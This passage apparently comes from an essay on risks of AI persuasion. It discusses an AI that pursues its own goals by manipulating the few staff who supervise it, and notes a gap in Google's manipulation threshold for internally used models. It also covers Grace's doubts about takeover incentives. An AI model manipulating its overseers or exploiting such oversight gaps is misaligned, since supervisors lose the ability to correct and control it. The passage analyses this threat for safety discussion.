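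In the third case, an AI pursues its own goals. It would not need to understand the public if it understood the few people who supervise it, so a comparison with states and companies could miss the danger. Google's manipulation threshold could miss it too, because the threshold covers people misusing a model, and its release rules don't apply to models that only Google's staff use.

For this case to be dangerous, the AI would need a reason to work against its supervisors as well as the ability. Grace doubts that most goals would give it one, because taking over the world is an extremely difficult way to achieve almost anything. But she also describes a future in which AI systems have no property or votes and nobody trusts them, yet people are always at risk of handing them power because the systems argue so well. In that future, the systems' influence over the people they talk to would be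 the main thing left to control.
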